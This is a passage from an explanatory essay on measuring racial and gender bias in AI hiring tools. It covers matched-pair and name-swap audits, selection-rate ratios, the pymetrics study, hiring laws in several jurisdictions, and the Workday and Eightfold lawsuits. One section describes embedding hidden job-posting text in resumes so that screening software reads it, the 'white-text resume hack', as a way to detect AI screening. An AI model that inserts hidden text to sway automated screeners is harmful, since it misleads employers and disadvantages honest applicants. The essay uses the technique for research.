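To study AI in the same way, a tester would send matched pairs of applications to many employers, wait for some to adopt an AI tool, and then send pairs to all of them again. The results would show whether adoption widened or narrowed the total gap, which is arguably what applicants care about most. They wouldn't isolate the model's own bias, because recruiters may also change how they work once they have the tool.

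This would be harder than studying the law. Agan and Starr could see on each form whether it asked about convictions, and they knew when the law took effect. Employers seldom announce when they switch on an AI ranking, although some publish notices to applicants. They also choose when to adopt it, perhaps because applications have surged or they are changing their recruiting in other ways. Agan and Starr had no earlier data to check whether the two kinds of store had been following the same trend. They argued that this assumption was plausible because head offices designed the forms while local managers made the callbacks. With AI, the people who buy the tool may also decide whom to interview.

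The sample would also have to be very large. The estimate combines four gaps, each with its own chance error, so each gap needs four times as many pairs as a study of a single gap would. Detecting a change of 1.2 points at the callback rates in process A would take about 22,000 pairs per gap, or nearly 180,000 applications in total. Kline and colleagues sent fewer than half that many. Agan and Starr could detect an effect with about 15,000 because it was three times as large, and even then their estimates were barely statistically significant.

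Testing once and comparing employers that use AI with those that don't would be cheaper, but misleading if the two groups hire for different jobs. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications for graduate jobs in 2016 and 2017. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below white men's in management but only 1.7 points below in office and administrative support. If employers mostly use AI for jobs with simple criteria and many applicants, where the gap may be smaller even without AI, the AI will look fairer than it is.

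Besides varying the name, Braun and colleagues randomly added credentials, such as programming and data-analysis skills, to some of the resumes. Two of these credentials narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by about 4 points in jobs where employers can screen on verifiable criteria, but not in jobs that depend more on judgment. An outsider can therefore learn something about how an employer screens by varying a second feature of the resume and measuring how the gap changes.

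### Text that only machines read

*The Prevalence and Consequences of Algorithms in Hiring*, a funded proposal presented by the Wharton School's Mack Institute, would send applications to thousands of jobs and embed the job posting in half of the resumes, where software would read it but people would not see it. If those resumes get more callbacks, software must be affecting the selection. The researchers would also vary race and gender to see whether the software affects some groups differently. The institute gives no results.

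The design should work well for finding out how many employers screen with software, but it may not show which step discriminates. Suppose the hidden posting raises the AI's shortlisting rates by half. In process A, the rates rise from 20% and 16% to 30% and 24%, and the fair recruiter calls back 30% of each shortlist, so the callback rates rise to 9.0% and 7.2%. In process B, the fair AI now shortlists 30% of both groups, and the biased recruiter calls back 30% and 24% of them, so the callback rates again rise to 9.0% and 7.2%. The tester would have four callback rates instead of two and still couldn't tell a biased AI from a biased recruiter.

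A stronger hidden text could distinguish process A from process B. If it got every applicant onto the shortlist, callback rates would be 30% for both groups under process A, but 30% for one group and 24% for the other under process B. Any remaining gap would come from the recruiter's decisions. This assumes the recruiter is as willing to call the additional applicants as those shortlisted before.

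The text may not stay hidden, either. Hiration, a resume company, warns in its blog post *Does the white-text resume hack actually work?* that applicant tracking systems extract the words as plain text, so the recruiter can read white letters on a white background in full. The post is weak evidence of how every product behaves, but a tester would have to rule out this possibility. A recruiter who finds the pasted job posting may reject the applicant for cheating, and may forgive Claire more readily than Keisha.

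### Hiring the screener

The tester can also act as the employer. For *Delegation in Hiring*, Cowgill and Perkowski (2024) hired 54 professional recruiters in the United States who screen applicants for companies. Each recruiter reviewed 16 invented applications for a software engineering job, 864 in all. Cowgill and Perkowski randomly varied the candidates' race, sex, university and previous employer. They call the method a two-sided audit because they also varied the race, sex and university of the manager who would supposedly interview the candidates.

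The recruiters decided whom to call back. They also estimated how likely each candidate was to accept an interview, pass it and take the job, which a correspondence study can't reveal. They thought women were 4 points more likely than men to accept an offer and about as likely to pass the interview. Cowgill and Perkowski conclude that callbacks depend about two-thirds on how the recruiter expects the employer to react and one-third on how the candidate will. (Their own regressions put the employer's part closer to three-quarters.)

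The screeners also had preferences that their clients didn't fully share. They were 21 points more likely to pick candidates from elite universities than other candidates. When Cowgill and Perkowski surveyed roughly 250 software managers about similar candidates, the difference was 5 points. The comparison is only suggestive, because the managers were answering a hypothetical question. But an outsider who had sent the same applications to the company would have seen the screeners' preference for elite universities and mistaken it for the company's.

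The recruiters called back Black candidates 4 percentage points more often than white ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. With 864 applications, the study was too small to rule out a gap against Black candidates as large as the 2.1 points Kline and colleagues found.

All the screeners in this experiment were people, but the method could be adapted to software. A tester could open an employer's account with a vendor, post a job, submit matched applicants and read the AI's output directly. It would be worth varying the employer too, because Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps when the prompt described a real company. But a vendor could refuse to sell to a tester or forbid testing in its contract.

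### Employers now look for invented applicants

In 2001 an invented applicant needed a plausible resume and a voicemail number. Employers are now much more suspicious, because some people apply under stolen or made-up identities. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that recruiters and hiring managers are struggling to tell real applicants from fake ones, citing a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 of them in five countries. More than half of the employers surveyed had added an extra human interview.

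An extra interview after the callback doesn't affect a correspondence study, but a check on the application itself does. Fraud-detection companies look for just the things that an invented applicant lacks:

- SEON's *Fake Candidate Fraud* recommends checking how old an email account is, how many online services it appears on, and whether it has turned up in data breaches. A brand-new address looks suspicious.
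- Crosschq's *Fraud Detection* describes a score based on the applicant's name, email, phone number, LinkedIn profile and resume.
- Fortune (2025) passed on advice to look out for LinkedIn profiles with few connections, little activity or gaps in the work history.

Two products from autumn 2026 go further. The payroll company Deel's tool checks identity from the application stage onward, according to *Deel launches security tool to spot fake remote hires* (Salivio, 2026). The background-check company Checkr combines biometrics with signals from the applicant's device, according to *Checkr layers biometrics, data analysis and fraud signals to catch fake candidates* (Burt, 2026). A tester who sends thousands of applications from a few office computers might fail a device check, and an invented applicant has no face for a biometric check to scan.

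These are mostly vendors' descriptions of their products, and they don't show how many employers run such checks before anyone reads the resume. If the checks treat all names alike, they don't create a false gap, but they waste applications. If a fraud check silently removes half of the test applications to employers like the hospital in process A, the callback rates fall to 3.0% and 2.4%, and the tester needs more than 11,000 pairs instead of 5,600.

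A check that reacts to names is a bigger problem because it would add a third stage at which Keisha could fare worse than Claire, and the tester would count its effect as part of the total gap. A real Keisha with ten years of email history and a full LinkedIn profile might pass the same check easily, in which case the test would overstate the discrimination that real applicants face.

Software can also detect that matched applications resemble each other. The hiring-software company Manatal says in *How to Identify Fake Candidates in Recruitment* that its analytics can flag identical resume structures. In a correspondence study by Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021), *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, people could also detect the test when they got more than one message from an uncommon minority group. Detection made the study understate discrimination.

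To avoid detection, testers usually make the two applications in a pair look different. Agan and Starr used different schools, past employers and email formats within each pair, and sent the two applications some time apart. But when an AI summarizes or ranks applicants, such differences can affect its output. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing only the spacing of resumes could push many of them off a shortlist, so two differently written resumes may get different results for reasons unrelated to the names. This increases the share of pairs with different results, so the tester needs more pairs.

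### Unknown tools and limits on testers

An outsider usually doesn't know exactly what system they are testing. The web address of an application form may show which company's tracking system the hospital uses, but not whether the hospital has turned on the AI feature, which criteria the recruiter typed in, or which model the vendor currently uses. A study that runs for a year may average over several versions of the model. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, an older OpenAI model favored white names and a later one favored Black names. If a vendor switched between two such models during a study, their biases would partly cancel out in the results.

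Testers working under ethics rules like those for Agan and Starr's study also couldn't ask a recruiter whether software had ranked the applicants. Their university's rules kept the study's assistants from collecting any information about the people they dealt with. The assistants answered callbacks with a short message saying that the applicant was no longer available.

Many job sites forbid false profiles in their terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington concluded that researchers who planned to test job sites with invented profiles would not commit a crime under the main American anti-hacking law merely by breaking such terms. Sites can still close the accounts, and the ruling doesn't cover forged documents, so a tester can't lawfully invent a passport to pass an identity check. Some employers in Agan and Starr's study required Social Security numbers.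 The researchers used invalid numbers to avoid using a real person's, and dropped the employers whose systems detected them. Those employers may differ from the rest, and as identity checks spread, the employers that outsiders can still test may become less typical.

The firms tested in audit studies were never fully typical. The economist Corinne Low, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton, objects that these studies can only cover firms that respond to cold applications.

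### Testing the tool itself

A tester with access to the AI avoids most of these problems. The tester doesn't have to disguise the second application or get past a fraud check, and knows which version produced the result. Sending applications from outside also takes more work. Agan and Starr needed a large team of student assistants to send about 7,500 pairs, less than a third of the number Gao and colleagues ran through each model. They also left out a few chains whose online forms took more than an hour to complete.

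A name swap also needs fewer pairs, because the two applications are otherwise identical and usually get the same result. If the AI shortlists only Claire in 5% of pairs and only Keisha in 1%, the gap is 4 points, as in process A, but p, the share of pairs with different results, is 0.06 instead of 0.296. About 290 pairs are then enough, compared with 1,450 for independent outcomes and 5,600 for callbacks.

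In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, argue for testing from the inside because submitting applications by hand can't keep up with how often companies retrain their matching software. They had language models write 100 resumes for five jobs, then add signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability, one at a time. They ranked the resumes with an embedding model of the kind such software uses. None of the signals moved scores or shortlist places beyond the limits they had set, though a measure of how far applicants moved within the ranking gave borderline results. The test can run again after every update.

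But it ends with the ranking, before a recruiter acts, and it leaves out the recruiter's criteria and the real competing applicants unless the employer helps. If an employer cooperates, researchers can follow real candidates from one stage to the next, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) does at a public employment agency.

Someone with results from both kinds of test can calculate how often the recruiter calls back shortlisted applicants, which neither test measures directly. If the hospital's AI shortlists 20% of white applicants and 16% of Black applicants, and the callback rates are 6.0% and 4.8%, then the recruiter calls back 30% of the white applicants on the shortlist (6.0/20) and 30% of the Black applicants on it (4.8/16). That points to process A and rules out B and C. The calculation is valid only if both tests used similar resumes, the same criteria and the same version of the software.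 It is also imprecise. With 5,600 pairs, the difference between the recruiter's two rates has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points either way, so a recruiter who called back 30% of the shortlisted white applicants and 26% of the shortlisted Black applicants could easily appear fair.

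## Selection-rate audits and what the law requires

An employer can also look for discrimination in its own records, without inventing applicants or swapping names. It counts how many people from each group applied and how many advanced, and compares the rates. American regulators have used this comparison since the 1970s, and New York City requires it for some hiring software. The comparison detects forms of unfairness that a matched-pair test can't, but the results are harder to interpret.

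### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a step. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 200 white and 100 Black people apply to the hospital, and the AI rates 60 of the white applicants and 21 of the Black applicants as strong matches. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 21/30, or 0.70.

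Under the four-fifths rule, a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, issued the rule with other agencies in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It is a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at more closely, so an employer with a ratio of 0.70 may have done nothing unlawful.

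A ratio can also be low by chance, so Bommasani and Bana, following the EEOC's guidance, count adverse impact only when the difference is statistically significant too. With selection rates s₁ and s₂, group sizes n₁ and n₂, and an overall selection rate p, the test is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

and z has to reach 1.96. For the hospital, p is 81/300, or 0.27, and z comes to 1.66. The ratio is well below four-fifths, but 300 applicants are too few to rule out chance. If four times as many people had applied and the rates had been the same, z would have been 3.3.

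### What selection rates include and leave out

Unlike a name swap, a comparison of selection rates detects the effect of a rule that turns away more women than men, as the hospital's preference for ten years of unbroken employment might. It also detects the effects of colleges, postcodes, hobbies and anything else that differs between groups on average. The rates come from people who actually applied, with resumes that researchers haven't edited.

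Under American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification. Selection rates are the usual starting point for proving disparate impact, whereas a matched-pair test is used to find something close to disparate treatment.

Selection rates are only a starting point because they don't show whether the applicants were equally qualified. Suppose the hospital advertises the payroll job at a college with mostly Black students, and 50 more Black applicants apply who have no payroll experience. If none of them passes, this outreach lowers the Black selection rate from 21% to 14% and the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.47, although the AI treats every resume as it did before.

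A good selection-rate ratio doesn't prove that the AI is fair either. If the women who apply are better qualified on average than the men, the AI could take a point off every woman's score and still pass both groups at the same rate.

*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article in a Miami law review, sets out the steps courts follow to deal with the question of qualifications. First, the applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served it as well with less impact on the group.

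### Why a summary has no selection rate

An auditor can calculate selection rates when the AI gives each applicant a yes or no, or a category, by counting the yeses or strong matches in each group. A numerical score doesn't by itself show who was selected, so for scores New York City's rules use the share of each group that scores above the median.

A four-sentence summary has no selection rate because it doesn't pass or reject applicants. An auditor could have a second model score the summaries and compare the scores, but would then be auditing that model too, and would have to choose the pass mark. The auditor can calculate a selection rate for the recruiter's decision, which is the first selection after the summary, but that rate combines the effects of the resume, the summary and the recruiter.

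An employer could isolate the summary's effect by randomly giving recruiters either the summary or the resume for each real application. It could then compare the impact ratio with summaries to the ratio with resumes, which wouldn't require anyone to decide which wording is more flattering.

### Four million applications screened by games

The largest selection-rate study of hiring software so far used records from pymetrics. Bommasani and Bana analyzed 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

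Pymetrics's software assessed applicants through 12 or 16 online games and did not read their resumes. The games were designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to use game results to distinguish at least 50 people already doing the job from random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, it recommended about 58% of the applicants for a position.

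Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar analysis with the same conclusion.

But people apply for particular jobs, and the federal guidelines judge employers job by job. When Bommasani and Bana calculated the ratios for each position, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, and on Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883. The affected positions were popular, receiving 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the group selected most often, about 11,500 more applications from Black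 applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

An invented example shows how pooling can hide this. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each of two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio of the lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Finance | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

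Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, in opposite directions, and the pooled figures look perfect.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for a general audience, claims more than the paper does. It says the study shows that "these tools increase racial bias", but the study has no data on how the same employers chose people without the software, so it can't show an increase. The summary also gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, when it is a share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one affected position was 30.7%.

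Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 had done so. They think they undercounted the adverse impact as a result. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have performed in the jobs or how well the models predicted that performance, so nobody can tell from these data whether an employer could have justified the differences in court.

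This software would have passed any matched-pair test that changed only applicants' names. Its models received only data from the games, so changing Claire's name to Keisha could not have altered her score. The company also tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice.

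The study can't show how large the gaps would be in software that summarizes or ranks resumes. Games and resumes carry different information about people, and a language model that summarizes resumes isn't trained to imitate one employer's current staff.

#### Rejected everywhere

The same records include applicants whom one vendor's software screened for several positions. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. If each model had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any.

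Part of the explanation is that an applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days, so several models score the same results, and 42 models served more than one company. Bommasani and Bana also ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Each of the 939 people with usable results would have been recommended by at least 52 models. But under a more realistic pattern of applications, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

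The researchers argue that this pattern is distinctive to hiring through a shared vendor. They compare it with Kline and colleagues' correspondence study, in which invented applicants' callbacks from different companies were statistically independent. The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak applicant will get more rejections than average from any set of competent employers, even if none of them share software. A better comparison would track real applicants at employers that don't use a common vendor.

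### Does an AI count if a person decides?

The hospital's lawyers might argue that a recruiter makes every decision and the AI only provides information. Whether that argument works depends on where the hospital is.

| Law | What brings an AI tool within it | A score or ranking that a person reviews | A free-text summary that a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "Simplified output" that substantially assists or replaces human discretion | Only if it carries the most weight or overrides other conclusions | Probably not covered |
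| EU AI Act | Use in recruiting or selecting people, with an exception for minor tasks | Covered | Covered if it evaluates the person |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing | Covered if the employer relies on it heavily | Unclear |
| California civil rights rules | Making a decision or facilitating a human one | Covered | Probably covered |
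| California privacy rules | Replacing or substantially replacing human decisions | Not covered if the review is genuine | Not covered if the review is genuine |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | Being a "substantial factor" in the decision | Covered if it could alter the outcome | Covered if it could alter the outcome |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Using AI with a discriminatory effect | Covered | Covered |

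#### New York City

Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is the only one of these laws built around the impact ratio. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, no more than a year before using it, and must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure may help somebody sue.

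The law covers tools that issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The city's rules add tags and rankings, and exclude software that only translates or transcribes text. A summary that ends by calling Claire an excellent fit arguably contains a recommendation, but the law probably doesn't apply to one that only condenses her resume.

Even a score is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgment. Most of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed said that they alone controlled their decisions. An employer that takes such statements at face value can conclude that it needs no audit. Bommasani and Bana cite research that identified employers' discretion over whether they are covered as one of the law's main weaknesses.

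They also point out that the city's guidance lets an auditor combine a vendor's data from many employers, and that its worked example seems to merge all the positions. Pymetrics would have passed an audit done that way.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III includes AI used for recruitment in this category, such as systems that analyze and filter applications or evaluate candidates. A system can be included even if a person makes the final decision.

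Article 6(3) contains an exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The exception never applies if the system profiles people, even though a vendor might describe its summaries as preparation. EU law defines profiling to include automated processing that evaluates someone's performance at work. A score or ranking of applicants almost certainly fits that definition, and a summary that ends by judging the applicant's suitability probably does too. A tool that turns resumes into a common format probably doesn't.

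The act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Vendors must design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and employers must assign the task to people with the necessary training and authority. Neither duty requires measuring whether recruiters correct a biased ranking, and the experiments on human oversight suggest they often don't.

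As adopted, the act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Whether an AI that informs a human decision counts as high-risk is a separate question.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. On a literal reading, an employer can avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter click "reject".

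The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

The ruling concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a recruiter who rejects everyone the AI rated D without opening their resumes. If it does, how often an employer's recruiters depart from the AI's ratings would be evidence about whether Article 22 applied. It's harder to define what following the AI means when it writes a summary instead of giving a rating.

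#### American states

California has two sets of rules, which lead to opposite answers. Civil rights rules in force since October 2025 cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making" about one. The employer must keep the relevant data for four years. If an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. The rules don't require testing, but an employer that has never tested lacks one of its better defenses in court.

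California's privacy rules for this kind of technology, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027, cover only tools that replace or substantially replace a human decision. The rules don't apply if the person involved knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Simply involving a person isn't enough, and the recruiter who told Surati and colleagues about moving applicants forward "almost blindly" wouldn't meet this standard.

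An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. The act now forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment or hiring. It also requires them to give notice that they use AI, but it doesn't require an audit. Its definition of AI includes systems that generate content, recommendations or decisions, so it covers tools that summarize applicants as well as tools that score them.

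Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed, covers AI that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that it assists the decision and could alter the outcome. A biased summary would qualify if it could keep an applicant from getting an interview. Having a person make the final decision doesn't exempt the employer, but someone has to show that the summary could have changed that decision. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports that legislators were still debating the act's terms in November 2025, mainly who should be liable for disparate impact, although it was due to take effect in 2026.

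Wilson and Caliskan report that Texas holds developers and users of AI liable only if they intended to discriminate. A low impact ratio alone would not prove a violation of that law. They also report that Virginia's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025.

### The federal government and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law on discrimination by employers. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact under it in 1971, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. Title VII applies whatever mix of people and software an employer uses.

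The current administration is trying to end the use of disparate impact. After an executive order in 2025, the Justice Department and the EEOC stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The office reasoned that an employer who can be liable for unequal results has a motive to make decisions by race to avoid such results.

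The opinion would also make such cases very hard to win. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports the opinion's position that courts should presume selection procedures are job-related and hold an employer liable only for a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness". Almost any ranking of resumes against a job posting would meet that standard.

A group of former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on July 1. They argue that the opinion departs from the statute's text and from decades of Supreme Court decisions, and relies on a separate opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated screening at all.

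The opinion binds federal agencies but not courts. Husch Blackwell's lawyers point out that it doesn't amend Title VII, that applicants can still sue, and that states can enforce their own laws. A disparate-impact case against the hospital is now much more likely to come from an applicant's lawyer than from the EEOC.

The EEOC may soon rescind its 1978 guidelines, the official source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposal to do so to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, and the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. One of those agencies, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for federal agencies, removed references to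 the guidelines from its regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis. Auditors could still calculate impact ratios without the guidelines, and New York City's law would still require those ratios.

The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the reports in which larger employers state the race and sex of their workforce. Those reports have never covered applicants, so they are little help in auditing an AI step, but they have helped the agency decide which employers to investigate.

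None of this weakens the ban on disparate treatment, which the administration says it wants to enforce. That could make matched-pair evidence relatively more valuable, including for white applicants, since most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' name-swap audit favored Black names. But a name swap might not prove disparate treatment in court, because the law generally requires intent to discriminate, and an employer may not know that names affect its software's output.

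### Two lawsuits

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued Workday in 2023. He says employers using its software rejected him 80 to 100 times, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. A federal court in California has let the case go ahead but has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

The court's most important ruling concerns who can be sued. Workday had argued that it only supplies software. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge rejected the idea that Workday is an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers, but accepted that it could be its customers' "agent". Mobley had plausibly claimed that employers delegated to the software their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

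In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed claims under California law to proceed. She also let stand a claim that the software screens people out through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their work history, which may reflect illness or disability. A name swap couldn't test that claim, because the gaps would be the same under either name. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on age discrimination.

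Workday and the plaintiffs now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. On November 10, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent applicants nationwide and asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. In the filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it "made none of the decisions", that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that most of the group have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

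Workday also argues that applicants report rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. Most applications end in rejection or silence everywhere, so a feature could cut a group's chances considerably and most of its members would still report the same thing. The comparison would need callback rates for each group of applicants.

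The case matters to auditors because those numbers may exist. The parties can evidently find out which employers have turned on an AI feature, which an outside tester usually can't do. Flanagan (2026), in *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself*, a post on a recruitment-training company's blog, says the court ordered Workday to hand over a list of the customers that use its AI tools. With that list and records of scores and rejections, an expert could compare employers before and after they enabled a feature, or calculate impact ratios for each job at both steps. But courts often keep such material confidential. According to Workday, the data also contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did no analysis of age.

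In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another hiring-software company, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that lets people check and correct the reports that companies sell about them. They don't need to prove discrimination under this law. They say that Eightfold collects information about applicants, some of it inaccurate, and gives employers a "likelihood of success" score that applicants can't see or dispute, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's summary of the complaint.

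In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. Eightfold argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The argument partly depends on where the data come from. The law firm ZwillGen raises the point that if applicants supplied most of the information themselves, the score looks less like a report compiled without their knowledge.

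If the plaintiffs win, vendors like Eightfold might have to investigate complaints and take steps to keep their information accurate, and employers would have to warn applicants before rejecting them because of a score. The warning would have to include a copy of the report, so applicants could see the AI output that the recruiter received. Researchers could collect these copies from volunteers.

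A collection of volunteers' copies would not be an audit. Employers have to send copies only to people they are about to turn down, so the collection would lack the successful applicants, and nobody could calculate a selection rate from it. It also would not contain matched pairs, since no two volunteers have the same resume. It would be more useful for finding errors, such as the payroll certificate missing from Keisha's file.

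### Should the law require tests of the AI and the recruiter together?

Most of these laws either apply to the tool or hold the employer responsible for the result. None requires employers to measure what their recruiters do with the AI's output. The way impact ratios combine is a good argument for requiring this.

When a selection process has two steps, the impact ratio between two groups for the whole process is the product of their ratios at each step. Suppose the AI's ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants is 0.85, and the recruiter's ratio among shortlisted applicants is also 0.85. Each step passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails with a ratio of 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85). Black applicants would get 28% fewer interviews per application than white applicants, even though the vendor's audit would be accurate and the recruiter might well pass one too.

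Testing the whole process would also close the gap in New York's law, because an employer could no longer avoid an audit by saying that a person decides. Whole-process testing is the only kind of selection-rate test that works for summaries. It would also check whether the reviewer makes a difference, as laws that exempt tools with human review assume. Based on their own experiment, Wilson and Caliskan argue that keeping a human in the loop doesn't protect against a biased AI, and they call for public funding of better impact assessments.

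A test of the whole process can't replace a test of the AI, because bias in one step can offset bias in the other. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had used a written exam to decide who could be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates, for a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that a larger share of all Black candidates than of all white candidates got promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was no defense, because the law protects each person the exam excluded, not just the group. By the same logic, a recruiter who favors Black applicants from the shortlist doesn't make up for an AI that kept another Black applicant off it.

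One of employers' reasonable objections to a mandate is that audits need a lot of data. If an employer invites 10% of white applicants and 8% of Black applicants, its ratio is 0.8, and it would need about 3,200 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A large hospital group might have that many for its most common jobs, but a small firm won't. Combining jobs or employers would provide enough applicants but could hide what pooling hid at pymetrics. Virginia's governor cited the burden on smaller firms as a reason for the veto.

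Responsibility is also harder to assign. A vendor can test its model but not the recruiters at thousands of customers. Workday argues against a single lawsuit on the grounds that its customers differ, and those differences are an equally good reason not to rely on a single audit by the vendor. That leaves the testing to the employer, which usually can't see inside the model and may not be told when the vendor changes it.

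Employers also worry about what an audit might find. An applicant's lawyer could demand the results, and an employer that responded to a low ratio by favoring one group would risk a disparate treatment claim from the others. The Justice Department's opinion adds to that worry. Matched-pair tests are safer in this respect because the remedy is to treat identical applications the same way.

Requiring employers to keep records would address several of these objections at little cost. If employers stored what the AI gave the recruiter, which version produced it, and what the recruiter did next, they or a court could calculate the ratio for either step or both whenever there were enough applicants. California already requires employers to keep much of this information for four years. Only large employers would have to run experiments.

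Records alone can't show how recruiters would have judged the people the AI screened out before any recruiter saw them. Bana suggested to HR Dive that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage regardless of the AI's output and see how they fare. The hospital could add ten such applicants to each batch of resumes without telling the recruiter which they were. Over enough batches, it would learn whether its recruiters would invite people the AI had rejected, and whether that happened more often with applicants like Keisha than with applicants like Claire.
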